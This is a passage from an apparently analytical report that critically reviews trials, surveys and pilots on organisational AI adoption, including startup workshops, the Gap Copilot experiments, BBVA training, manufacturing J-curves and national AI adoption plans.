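| Revenue | 1.9 times as much | Founders' weekly reports |
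| Outside capital wanted | 39.5% less | Founders' expectations |
| Labour wanted | No change | Founders' expectations |

Only 1.6% of startups dropped out of this randomised trial, which makes it the best evidence so far that what leaders learn about AI, apart from whether they have access to it, can change a firm's results.

The trial randomly assigned workshops, not workflow redesigns, and some founders who attended probably redesigned nothing. It therefore doesn't support summaries like Nielsen's, which said that startups that redesigned whole workflows earned 90% more than equally equipped peers. Kim and colleagues did estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%, but this assumes that the workshops affected revenue only by adding uses of AI. Ranger's story also taught founders to start selling a service before they had built a product, which could bring in early revenue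 without any AI.

The trial doesn't support another common reading, that access and skills no longer matter, because every startup had the tools and the technical classes. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports the researchers' conclusion that the main obstacle is neither the cost of the technology nor a lack of skills, but the trial can't establish that either. (Koning helps to run one of the institute's labs.) The startups in the comparison group found about six uses each, and the classes may have helped them find some of those. Workshops like these might achieve much less in a firm whose staff have never had any training.

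### How the researchers counted uses of AI

Founders filled in weekly progress reports, which the researchers used to count uses of AI. According to Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a commentator's close reading of the paper, drafted with AI help, two people independently judged whether each entry was a genuine use of AI and whether the startup had already reported it. A third settled disagreements. If a founder reported using the AI model Claude for coding one week and for "vibecoding" (having AI write software from plain descriptions) another week, this counted as one use.

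The checks prevent double counting, but they can't find uses that founders never mentioned. Founders in the AI workshops heard every week that they should look for uses across the whole firm, so they had more reason to notice small ones and write them down. Some of the 2.7 extra uses per startup may therefore reflect better reporting rather than more use. One example in the paper is a founder who used AI to help with an accelerator application, which has little to do with production.

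The count also ignores quality. Thinking Aides describes a startup that used an AI agent as a clinical affairs specialist to draft plans for medical trials, apparently with no expert to check them. The total counts this the same as a well-supervised use. The researchers also found that the extra uses were concentrated in product development and strategy. This finding is less certain than the total because an AI model sorted the uses into categories, and one category mixed AI features that customers would buy with AI that founders used for their own planning.

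Revenue is a better test than the number of uses, because a customer has to decide that the product is worth paying for.

### Why an average startup shouldn't expect to double its revenue

The largest gains in revenue and investment were among the top tenth of startups. A few firms can greatly raise a group's total. For example, if two groups each have ten startups, nine startups in each group might earn $1,000. If the tenth earns $11,000 in the comparison group and $29,000 in the other, the totals are $20,000 and $38,000. The second group has 1.9 times the revenue of the first, although nine of its ten startups earned nothing extra.

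The real results were less extreme, since Buteau reports that the workshops helped startups at all levels. But Thinking Aides points to a chart in which 48.1% of the comparison group and 46.6% of the workshop group had any revenue. If the chart shows revenue at the end of the programme, the workshops didn't increase the share of startups earning money, and the whole gain came from startups that earned more. The Harvard institute describes one startup that went from nothing to $40,000 in ten weeks after automating how it checked and priced bids. With sales this small, a few such cases could change the average considerably.

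The researchers had also planned to judge the trial mainly by outcomes other than revenue. When they registered it as *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), they named three primary outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of each startup's progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The revenue result shouldn't be dismissed, because the researchers had said in advance they would measure it, but it is one of many results, and the most impressive of many is more likely than the others to be partly due to luck. The working paper came out in March 2026, less than six months after the programme, so it couldn't report six-month survival.

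The 39.5% fall in demand for capital, about $220,000 per startup, needs the most careful interpretation. The registration describes the measure as "investment expectations", meaning how much founders thought they would need, and those in the AI workshops had just studied a company that managed without much outside money. They may be right that they need less, but the Harvard institute is wrong to treat their forecasts as proof that AI lets firms grow without matching increases in inputs.

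Nielsen took the labour result to mean that AI eliminated no jobs, but the researchers registered a plan to measure labour demand by the job openings founders expected to post. The median startup had four people, and few firms of that size can do without anyone.

### Whether startups resemble established firms

The founder of a four-person company can attend a workshop and change how everybody works the next day. After the same workshop, a branch manager at an insurer would need permission from IT, legal and compliance, and perhaps the agreement of a works council. The insurer would also have to change an existing process, whereas many of the startups were designing theirs for the first time, since only 52.6% had launched a product when the programme began. The founders had also chosen to join a programme about AI, so they were probably keener on it than most managers.

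In the Indian textile trial, advice alone led to much less change than advice with practical help. Startup founders seem to have needed only the examples, perhaps because they could carry out the advice themselves. In a larger firm, examples alone might work about as well as advice alone did in the Indian plants.

Large employers might gain more than startups from seeing how others redesigned their work. An insurer has hundreds of processes, compared with a startup's few, so it may have more places where AI would help and more to gain from a systematic search. It also has years of records that could show where cases get stuck. This argument and the opposing one are both plausible. One good trial of startups supports the claim that showing leaders these examples improves results, but nobody has run the trial in large, established firms.

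### A compulsory way of working with AI

Large firms often prescribe a new procedure instead of letting each team work out its own. Microsoft researchers tested a prescribed procedure at the clothing retailer Gap, which had already given staff Copilot (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*). They put 388 employees into pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet on Microsoft Teams, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

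The procedure lowered the average score, which was 10.7 out of 22 for pairs who had to follow it and 15.6 for pairs who worked freely. It also led more pairs to hand in nothing, 26 of 97 compared with 4 of 97 among those who worked freely.

Farach and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in the design. All the free pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so the gap between them could come from the procedure or the time of day. The researchers point out that tiredness would need an effect of 0.81 SD to explain the gap, while the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research are about 0.3 SD. This makes tiredness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other problems that afternoon. Of the 165 people in the afternoon group who answered questions about how they had worked, 77 had been unable to meet their partner online, and only 37 had used Copilot together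 as intended. If the connection was bad that day, it may explain part of the gap.

The scoring is another weakness. An AI model graded the plans and tended to give longer ones higher marks, and the free pairs wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for the others. Adjusting for length reduces the gap by a third, to about 3.3 points. Human graders who marked a sample without knowing which group wrote each plan also gave the free pairs higher scores.

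The result is easier to believe because it is awkward for Microsoft, whose products the procedure relied on. It doesn't contradict the startup trial, because those founders chose which parts of their work to reorganise, while the Gap employees had to follow someone else's method, with a deadline, on the day they first saw it. It also doesn't show that prescribed procedures always fail, since a team that used this one for a month might have become faster. But "redesign the workflow" can mean different things, and a poorly chosen redesign can be worse than leaving people alone.

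### Training people to think differently about AI

The researchers compared two kinds of training at Gap on the same day. The morning group learned Copilot's features and how to write instructions for it. The afternoon group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", giving it context and going back and forth with it instead of using it like a search engine. Each employee then wrote a response to three worries about AI at the company, including job losses.

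Average scores were 18.1 out of 20 for the afternoon group and 17.3 for the morning group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The task was too easy to distinguish the groups, since 68% of the documents got full marks. The researchers therefore also compared the share of perfect scores, and the thought-partner training looks better on that measure, with 77% in the afternoon group and 62% in the morning group.

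The researchers chose that comparison after seeing the scores, and it leaves out everyone who handed in nothing, which was 107 of the 194 people in the afternoon group and 71 of the 194 in the morning group. People who finish the last exercise of a long training day are probably the keener ones, and the afternoon group had lost more of the others. The advantage of the thought-partner training disappears if the count includes everyone the researchers assigned, because 67 people in the afternoon group (35%) produced a perfect document, compared with 76 in the morning group (39%).

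Employees in the afternoon group became more enthusiastic about experimenting with AI between the first exercise and the second. But they had started the second exercise with lower opinions of AI than the morning group, apparently because the compulsory procedure had frustrated them. Farach and colleagues think most of the rise was recovery from that low point. A company that surveyed only its trained staff, before and after, would have reported that the training had improved their attitudes to AI.

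Because both groups had some training, the experiment can't show whether training staff in Copilot is worthwhile, but it gives managers no good reason to pay extra for a course that promises a new mindset.

### Training and reminders at a bank

*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan for a much larger trial that addresses the more basic question. It set out to test training and reminders with about 10,000 employees at one of Europe's largest banks. The investigators include staff of the Spanish bank BBVA and of OpenAI, which supplies the bank's AI tools. Employees would be divided at random into four equal groups. One would get short, specialised training sessions, another emails that encouraged use and shared examples, a third both, and the fourth neither. The training and emails ran from 18 May to 14 June 2026.

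The four groups let the researchers test whether the two methods work better together. Suppose that employees who get neither emails nor training send 20 messages a week to the AI tool, those who get emails send 24, those who get training send 26, and those who get both send 35. Emails alone add 4 messages and training alone adds 6, but together they add 15, so 5 of the extra messages come from the combination. Change management firms usually sell training and communication as a package, and this is the right way to test whether the package has a larger effect than its parts do separately. With about 2,500 people in each group, the trial could also detect effects of less than 0.1 SD, which are too small for any other study in this section to find.

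Its registered end date was 31 October 2026, but the researchers do not appear to have published any results by early December.

The results will be more informative about use than about performance. The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, and the second is the number of days on which they send any. Both come from computer logs, which are more reliable than employees' own reports of how often they use AI. But an employee who needs five messages to get what a skilled colleague gets in one will count as the heavier user. The planned measures of time saved and usefulness rely on employees' own opinions. The researchers will also measure what share of employees' AI messages go to OpenAI rather than to Google's Gemini, which is more useful to OpenAI than to the bank.

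The researchers also assigned individuals rather than whole branches, so trained staff can pass on tips to colleagues in the other groups and anyone can forward an email. The trial may therefore understate the effects of the training and emails.

Even so, the trial should be far more useful than the figures OpenAI has already published about the same bank, which have no comparison group. OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025) reported that staff saved three hours a week each and that 83% of users were active every week. If 83% is right, most employees in the trial may already have been regular users, so the most interesting result will be for the minority who weren't. The registration calls them "laggards" and gives them particular attention.

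Researchers can better judge whether training is worthwhile by measuring the work itself. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) randomly assigned a short self-directed course on writing precise instructions and checking the AI's output, with task performance as the main outcome.

### Requiring people to use AI

Some firms tell staff to use AI tools. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a firm that set a target of 200 queries to its AI assistant. First-time use rose sharply afterwards, but employees reported that the target was a substantial burden. Sales also rose among employees whose individual output the researchers could see.

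It isn't surprising that more people tried the assistant once they had to. This doesn't show that they got anything out of it, because the researchers could see the queries but not whether staff used the answers. Some employees may have sent queries just to reach the target. The rise in sales is encouraging, though sales staff may have had a good season for other reasons. The researchers say that firms may need to revise their incentives over time and that lower targets are not always better. A target might be a reasonable way to get people to try a tool but a poor way to keep them using it well. This fits the earlier advice to start with learning goals, but nobody has compared a learning goal with a query target in a randomised trial.

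### Telling managers that AI will replace jobs

Kotter's followers often start an AI programme by explaining how much change AI will soon bring. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain each watched one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, one summarised evidence that it replaces workers, and one listed neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans.

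Managers who had watched the video on replacing workers were less willing to adopt AI or argue for it than those who had watched the neutral video, by 0.4 to 0.5 SD. About two in three of them scored below the neutral group's average. They also planned to employ fewer people, by 0.2 SD. They wanted less AI as well as fewer staff, although managers who thought AI could do the work of staff might have been expected to want more of it.

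The video on productivity had no detectable effect on average, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect above 0.2 SD. More than 70% of the managers were already positive about AI before watching, so there were few left to persuade. The video did make managers more willing to argue for AI if their teams seldom used it or their executives gave it little support. This suggests that a company gains little from telling managers again that AI is useful, unless they are new to it.

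The study measured only the managers' stated intentions. The managers came from a paid online panel, they answered within minutes of watching the video, and their answers didn't commit them to buying or cancelling anything. Some may have thought it would look callous to recommend AI straight after a film about people losing their jobs. The effect might have disappeared within a week, particularly if a manager's director was asking for progress on AI. Merritt and colleagues call middle managers potentially "decisive bottlenecks", but they didn't observe any manager holding up an AI project.

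The result still counts against one version of the urgency claim, because the alarming message moved managers away from the tool. It is more direct evidence than most of what Stouten and colleagues had. But the experiment didn't test a message about competitors, which is what Kotter usually has in mind. A firm that hides likely job losses from its managers would also have other problems when they found out. A better lesson is that a company should be able to tell managers what will happen to their teams before it asks for their support, since they will hear about job losses from the news anyway.

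### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies try to make AI easier to accept by describing it as a colleague. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The researchers, most of whom work at BCG's research institute, then ran an experiment to test whether describing AI as a colleague affects how carefully managers check its work.

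Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents that contained errors. The documents were either job descriptions or budgets, and managers in the same field got the same ones. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. Wiles and colleagues analysed the answers of 813 managers and found no significant average difference between these groups on any main outcome.

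They did find differences among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their charts. In this group, managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts had accuracy scores about 16% lower than managers who thought they had used a tool. The score combines the share of errors managers caught with the share of their corrections that were right. The ALEX-3 group also asked for someone else to review the documents 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the tool group, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. They assigned about 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI.

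These findings are plausible, because a manager who thinks of the AI as a subordinate may feel that mistakes are the subordinate's fault. But if 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations that put AI on their charts, the findings rest on only about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each description. Organisations also chose for themselves whether to put AI on their charts, and those that do are more often large and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found that neither size, industry nor the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern.

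In the experiment, describing AI as a colleague didn't make managers keener to adopt it or learn about it, though companies that use the description probably hope it will lead staff to use AI more. The description may also weaken checking, which matters most for work where mistakes are hard to spot. A company loses nothing by calling the software a tool and naming the person who answers for its output.

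### What the trials leave out

None of these experiments tested AI champions. The startup workshops and the BBVA emails came closest, since both spread examples of what other people had done with AI. But the successful hospital trials relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues, not on case studies about companies in other industries or emails from head office. The claim that champions help is untested for AI, and the hospital trials remain the best guide to it.

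No trial compared AI rollouts where staff helped choose the uses with rollouts where managers chose them. The Gap experiment comes closest because half the pairs could decide how to work, but it lasted 30 minutes and those decisions were only about how to write one document. The startup founders also decided for themselves, but they were managers rather than staff.

Most of the experiments were also short. The Gap study took a day, the managers' survey about 20 minutes and the startup programme around ten weeks. These periods are too short to show whether a practice will last, or will bring benefits after a slow start. BBVA's researchers planned to follow employees' use into the eighth week, longer than most of the experiments but still shorter than many AI rollouts.

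## What surveys, company records and pilots show about AI adoption

Surveys and company records let researchers compare thousands of firms over several years, which the experiments with AI could not do. Such data provide much of the support for the popular claim that results from AI depend more on how a company is organised than on the technology it buys. Sadun, a Harvard Business School professor, writes in *Management and Reskilling in the Age of GenAI* that "Technology creates capacity; organizations determine value." Sadun cites research with two colleagues on American-owned firms in Europe, which got more productivity from the same IT spending than European firms did. The three attribute this to flexible organisation, promotion on merit and decentralised decisions.

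Data like these can show how widely AI has spread, how long results take to appear and which kinds of firm do better, but not that a firm would get the better firms' results by copying their practices. The American-owned firms may also have had better products or richer parent companies, which a European rival would not have gained by starting to promote on merit.

### How many firms and workers use AI

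Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026, *Fortune* was reporting a Census figure of about a quarter.

The figure of 10% for September 2025 that Sadun (2025) quoted in *Management and Reskilling in the Age of AI* comes from a different survey question than the later figure, and comparing the two makes the growth look faster still. As the Federal Reserve (2026) points out, the Census Bureau asked until November 2025 whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and then began asking about any business function. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot would probably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

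Weighting firms by number of employees also raises the figure, because large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% with that weighting. In Census data for August 2026 on *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

Surveys of employees give even higher numbers. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reported that daily use was 13% in February. A plan that says "half of workers use AI" may describe a workforce in which about one person in six uses it daily.

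### What happened in American factories

The most detailed evidence about results concerns an older kind of AI. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau on a survey of about 28,500 factories covering 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Managers reported uses such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of the factories used any AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and measured differences on it in standard deviations.

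Plants that used more AI produced more, but they also tended to be bigger. When the researchers compared plants of similar size, industry, management and equipment, the advantage disappeared. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use was 1.33% less productive, measured as output relative to all inputs.

The researchers also had records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, so they could compare each firm with its own past. Productivity fell by about 2% for each standard deviation (SD) of AI use. But firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster from 2017 to 2021. Their employment grew by 0.8 percentage points more for each SD of AI use in 2017, while total employment in the sector shrank by 1.5%. Their sales and output per worker also grew slightly more.

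The later growth is less certain than the early loss because the growth estimates include only firms still operating in 2021. If AI drove some firms out of business, those firms are missing from the estimates. McElheran and colleagues accept that their long-run estimates are probably too favourable. They also don't know what year each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long a typical plant took to recover.

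### How the researchers estimated a 44% loss

Well-run plants may adopt AI sooner and would have done well without it, which would hide some of the losses from adopting it. McElheran and colleagues tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, something that makes some plants more likely to adopt AI but, by assumption, affects their productivity in no other way.

As their instrument, the researchers used managers' answers to a question about what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 12% of managers mentioned a lack of AI expertise. Plants whose managers didn't mention it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 SD, and produced about 6% less per worker. If AI expertise affects productivity only by leading plants to use AI, AI caused the whole 6% gap. A full SD of AI use is about 12 times as large a difference, so its effect should be about 12 times as large on the researchers'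 logarithmic scale, on which losses compound. That comes to a 54% loss of output per worker. Accounting for the plants' equipment reduces it to 44%, the figure the paper highlights.

The calculation magnifies errors by the same factor of 12. If the plants without a shortage of expertise were 1% less productive for some unrelated reason, correcting for that would reduce the estimated loss from 54% to about 48%. Such a difference is plausible because managers who report a shortage of AI experts may have looked into AI seriously and be more ambitious in other ways.

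The researchers tested their assumption on plants where expertise made no difference to AI use, such as workshops that make one-off products. They found no significant productivity gap there, as expected if the assumption holds. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6%, so the test is only mildly reassuring.

Even a correct estimate would describe only the 3% or so of plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise. A plant with excellent data that would have adopted AI anyway might have lost little or gained. The researchers seem to have become more cautious, since the phrase "causal evidence" appeared in an earlier abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) but not in the December 2025 abstract. Planners can be fairly confident that many early adopters lost productivity at first, because the results of all three methods suggest this, but 44% is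 not a reliable forecast of the loss.

### Why older plants lost more

The losses fell mostly on plants at least 25 years old. Among these plants, heavier use of AI was associated with dropping management practices that had worked before. Shop-floor staff reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. For example, a factory that installs software to predict breakdowns might cancel the morning meeting at which operators used to report strange noises. The systematic reviews found good support for combining goals with feedback, so performance reviews and shared targets may have been the wrong practices to drop.

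McElheran and colleagues estimated that dropped management practices explain roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants. They sensibly based the value of good management partly on an experiment, the Indian textile trial. But half is probably too high, because they compared the 32% loss from the dropped practices directly with the total loss of 68%. Percentage losses compound, so a plant that has lost 32% must lose another 53% of what remains to end up 68% down. Allowing for this, the practices explain about a third of the loss.

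Nobody assigned plants to keep or drop their meetings, so the link may have another cause. For example, the loss of a plant's best managers could have led it to buy AI, cancel meetings and produce less.

Older firms may also struggle because of sunk investment. Sadun notes that factories took about 40 years to make full use of electricity, partly because existing owners had money tied up in buildings designed for steam. Newcomers could lay out a factory from scratch. McElheran and colleagues also found smaller losses at firms whose strategy was to enter new markets, but competing on low cost didn't seem to help.

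### Judging a pilot on a J-curve

The manufacturers' early losses and later growth fit a J-curve. Suppose a team that settles 1,000 insurance claims a month pilots an AI tool. The table shows what might happen with a tool that eventually helps and with one that never does.

| Months after the start | Claims a month with a good tool | Claims a month with a poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 900 | 900 |
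| 4 to 6 | 950 | 950 |
| 7 to 9 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 10 to 12 | 1,050 | 950 |
| 13 onwards | 1,100 | 950 |

With either tool, the team has settled 450 fewer claims after six months than it would have without one. With the good tool, it is still 300 claims behind after a year, catches up in month 15 and then gains 100 claims a month. A manager who judges the pilot at six months can't tell the two tools apart from these figures and will probably cancel both. A manager who keeps the poor tool because "this is just the J-curve" makes the opposite mistake, and the six-month figures don't support that decision either.

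A company can tell the two tools apart by month nine. Before it starts, it could therefore set targets for how many claims the team should settle per month at nine and twelve months, and keep a second team on the old method to account for busy and quiet seasons. It could also check in the first six months whether staff are making fewer mistakes with the tool each month. If they aren't, there is less reason to expect a recovery.

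Not every tool causes a dip. The factories had to rearrange physical production, and they built up more half-finished goods and bought more robots. A chatbot that drafts letters may save time in its first week, so a six-month pilot could be long enough. The more work a company has to redesign around a tool, the stronger the case for waiting.

Economists disagree about where the United States is on such a curve. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of McElheran's co-authors, thinks the country is entering the "harvest phase". Productivity has picked up, but Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the gain. Industries that had adopted more AI grew faster, but this explained little of the national improvement.

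### Clear strategies and good managers

Gallup has surveyed the same panel of American workers repeatedly, which makes its data better than most surveys for studying managers. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses answers from 33,743 of them between 2023 and early 2026. The share using AI at least a few times a week rose from under 10% to 27%. Workers who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users. Workers who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to say there was a clear plan.

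This seems to support the advice that managers should explain a change and back it. But Makridis's main comparison adjusts for characteristics such as age and education, not industry, and about 60% of technology workers use AI frequently, compared with 15% of hospitality workers. Suppose that 70 out of 100 technology workers and 20 out of 100 hospitality workers have a clear plan, and that plans have no effect on AI use. Of the 90 workers with a plan, 45 (50%) would be frequent users, compared with 30 (27%) of the 110 without one. A survey would show a 23-point gap even though the plans did nothing.

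Frequent users may also be more likely to notice a plan, and a company whose staff already use AI heavily has more reason to write one.

Makridis partly tested for such sorting by comparing workers with their own earlier answers. Across different people, the link between frequent AI use and engagement (involvement in and enthusiasm for work) was 0.21 SD stronger where there was a clear plan, but it was only 0.06 SD stronger when the same person was compared over time. So more than two-thirds of the pattern may have come from differences between people rather than from the plans. Among workers who changed employers, frequent use without a plan went with more burnout, and a plan offset most of the increase. This gives some support to the idea that plans help, but people choose which jobs to move to, and the sample was small.

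Makridis does not claim to have identified causes, and workers rated their own productivity. Gallup, which employs Makridis, also sells management advice. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* says that reported gains are stronger when managers actively support the use of AI, but this could simply be because good managers support useful tools. Gallup also reports that 31% of American employees were engaged in both 2024 and the first half of 2026, although frequent AI use more than doubled over roughly that period. Evidently, the spread of AI alone has not raised engagement.

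A stronger way to study managers is to see what happens to a team when its manager changes. Sadun and colleagues did this inside firms and found that many more staff took up training after a middle manager who supported it took over their team. The team stays largely the same, so the result is less likely to reflect which firms have good managers. The study doesn't show whether the trained staff worked better.

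### Danish employers who encouraged chatbots

The Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, and could check their answers against official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* is the latest version of the paper, which first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

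| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Encouragement, which costs almost nothing, was associated with a larger difference in adoption than a company chatbot was. It was also associated with larger reported time savings and better quality. Where employers did all three, 28% of workers used a chatbot every day, compared with 7% where employers did nothing.

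This is better evidence than the Gallup comparison because Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers within the same occupation. Firm age, size, productivity and similar characteristics explained only 1.3% of the remaining differences in encouragement, so the employers that encouraged AI use were not obviously better firms. The results also held when they used colleagues' reports of the employer's policy, which addresses the concern that keen users are more likely to remember being encouraged. An enthusiastic head of department could still explain both the encouragement and the use.

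Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who took up chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Two years after the launch, they could rule out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. Trends in employment and total pay were also no different at workplaces that combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, although 19% of their workers said they were saving more than an hour a day.

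The findings do not rule out an effect of chatbots on output, since employers may not pass on gains within two years and the researchers had no company accounts after 2022. In the survey, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, some of which existed only because of AI. Quality checks, ethics and compliance made up about 35% of the new AI-related work, and many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI. A lawyer who saves an hour of drafting but spends most of it checking the draft can honestly report a large saving while the firm gets little extra work.

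The records end in December 2024, when most workers had chatbots and few had AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how the tools of late 2026 affect pay.

### Time saved and work done

Government pilots of AI office assistants have mostly measured how much time staff think they save. In the largest British pilot, the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to about 20,000 civil servants for the last three months of 2024. Users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to its 2025 findings. That is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day, which would be a large gain if the time went into useful work.

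The pilot relied on users' estimates, which may be optimistic, so it can't show whether Copilot saved time. People may remember the letter that Copilot drafted in a minute and forget the ten minutes they spent correcting another one. The pilot also had no comparison group, though a group like the one the Department for Work and Pensions used would not correct for that optimism.

In tasks set by the Department for Business and Trade, people with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than those without it. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department observed only a few people, so the differences may be due to chance or individual skill. But anyone judging Copilot by a diary of minutes saved would count the slides as a success, even if a colleague later had to fix them.

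In a study cited by Sadun, Dillon and colleagues randomly allocated Copilot licences in 66 firms. Staff with a licence spent 31% less time writing emails, but the time they spent in meetings didn't change. One likely reason is that people can change how they write emails on their own, whereas shortening a meeting needs the agreement of everyone in it. Managers would be expected to matter most for changes that need agreement.

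Sadun and colleagues studied a Colombian bank with 10,000 employees that introduced apps, branch by branch, for routine jobs such as opening accounts, and promised not to fire anyone. Customers moved to the apps and productivity rose, but staff, particularly those who had been there longest, rarely used the freed time for more complex work such as loans to small businesses. The gap between long-serving and newer staff closed after the bank introduced an incentive for that work. The apps were not generative AI, and something else may have changed when the incentive arrived, but the result fits the football makers' experience that a targeted payment can succeed where a general message doesn't.

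A department could find out whether saving 26 minutes a day leads staff to complete more work by counting the work they complete. Suppose its caseworkers close an average of 20 cases a week, with a standard deviation (SD) of four between caseworkers. A 6% gain would be 1.2 extra cases a week, or 0.3 SD. A randomised trial with about 175 caseworkers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

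## Evidence on national programmes for business adoption and worker transition

A government that wants a whole economy to adopt AI cannot direct businesses the way an insurer can direct its branches, for example by giving 20 of them an AI tool and seeing whether they close more cases. Yet ministers and their advisers describe the task much as a change manager would, as a matter of leadership, culture, trust and urgency.

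### What the plans claim

Britain's plans come from "AI Champions", senior people the government appointed to speed up adoption in its priority industries. The UK government's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) collects six of these plans, first published in June. The November update only corrected figures in the creative industries plan. Rees and Dhawan's *AI Adoption Plan* later covered financial services, and the government's website now labels it a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government.

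Ministers described the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans as independent and not formally part of government strategy. They set out their own view in the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), but most of its main claims go further than the evidence cited in the footnotes.

| Claim in the response | Evidence cited | What that evidence can show |
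|---|---|---|
| Schemes for particular sectors work better than economy-wide ones | Research on which barriers firms report | Barriers differ between firms |
| Businesses learn best from their peers | A review that found peer groups generally effective | Peer groups help, but not that they beat other methods |
| Adoption is faster and deeper when workers are involved | The Pissarides Review, a research programme on technology and work | Mostly an association |
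| The best-managed firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI | An official survey of management practices | An association |

The evidence for the first claim could also support a different policy, with separate schemes for small and large firms. Among large firms, 90% named high cost as a significant barrier, compared with 72% of the smallest businesses. If barriers vary by size as well as by industry, separate schemes might work better.

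In *AI Adoption Plan*, Sayed (2026) wrote that the main barrier in professional and business services, such as law and accountancy, is "cultural rather than technical". But Sayed also reported that three-quarters of these firms were not ready on basics such as data and monitoring, which are at least partly technical, and that 69% had already expanded their AI training. Sayed warned that staff skills were getting ahead of firms' systems and processes, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that companies buy technology and neglect people. Sayed advises consultancy clients for a living, and so has a commercial interest in diagnosing the barrier as cultural.

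The plan for advanced manufacturing is more cautious. Its summary in the UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026) says success depends on leadership, skills, trust and readiness "as much as on technology", but gives no percentages. The plan's author, Chris Dungey, proposes a three-stage route (Scan, Pilot, Scale), "lighthouse" factories to show others what works, and a skills and culture campaign.

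The Australian Public Service AI Plan covers the government's own staff. Its chapter on capability, *People*, promises compulsory training in AI basics, a Chief AI Officer in each agency to drive cultural change, and consultation to foster "a sense of ownership and support for change". It points to workplace agreements that already require consultation, but cites no studies. Its standard for consultation is good, since staff and unions should be able to influence a decision before managers make it. Experiments on participation suggest that such consultation will improve attitudes more reliably than output.

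Canada's strategy, *AI for All*, has six pillars around three values (trust, opportunity and sovereignty) and treats adoption as the link between those values, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Its diagnosis is that Canada helped invent modern AI but has not used it widely. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* reports that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and that only about 8% of small and medium-sized firms had adopted it. One remedy, described in Aird & Berlis' *Canada's 2026 AI Strategy*, is a $500 million Business Development Bank of Canada programme that helps smaller firms finance AI tools, which assumes that a lack of finance is what holds them back.

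The American plan comes from the task force run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and NVIDIA. In its preliminary findings, *AI and the Future of Work* (SCSP, 2026), the task force compared adoption started by workers with adoption directed by executives. It concluded that executives' directives fail without guidelines, training and defined uses. The notes to that passage mostly cite remarks by the task force's own members and staff at a March meeting. The task force then used the trial of 515 startups to argue that the best approach combines executive leadership with workers' own search for uses. The trial can't support this conclusion because it compared two kinds of workshop for founders and had no group in which executives directed adoption.

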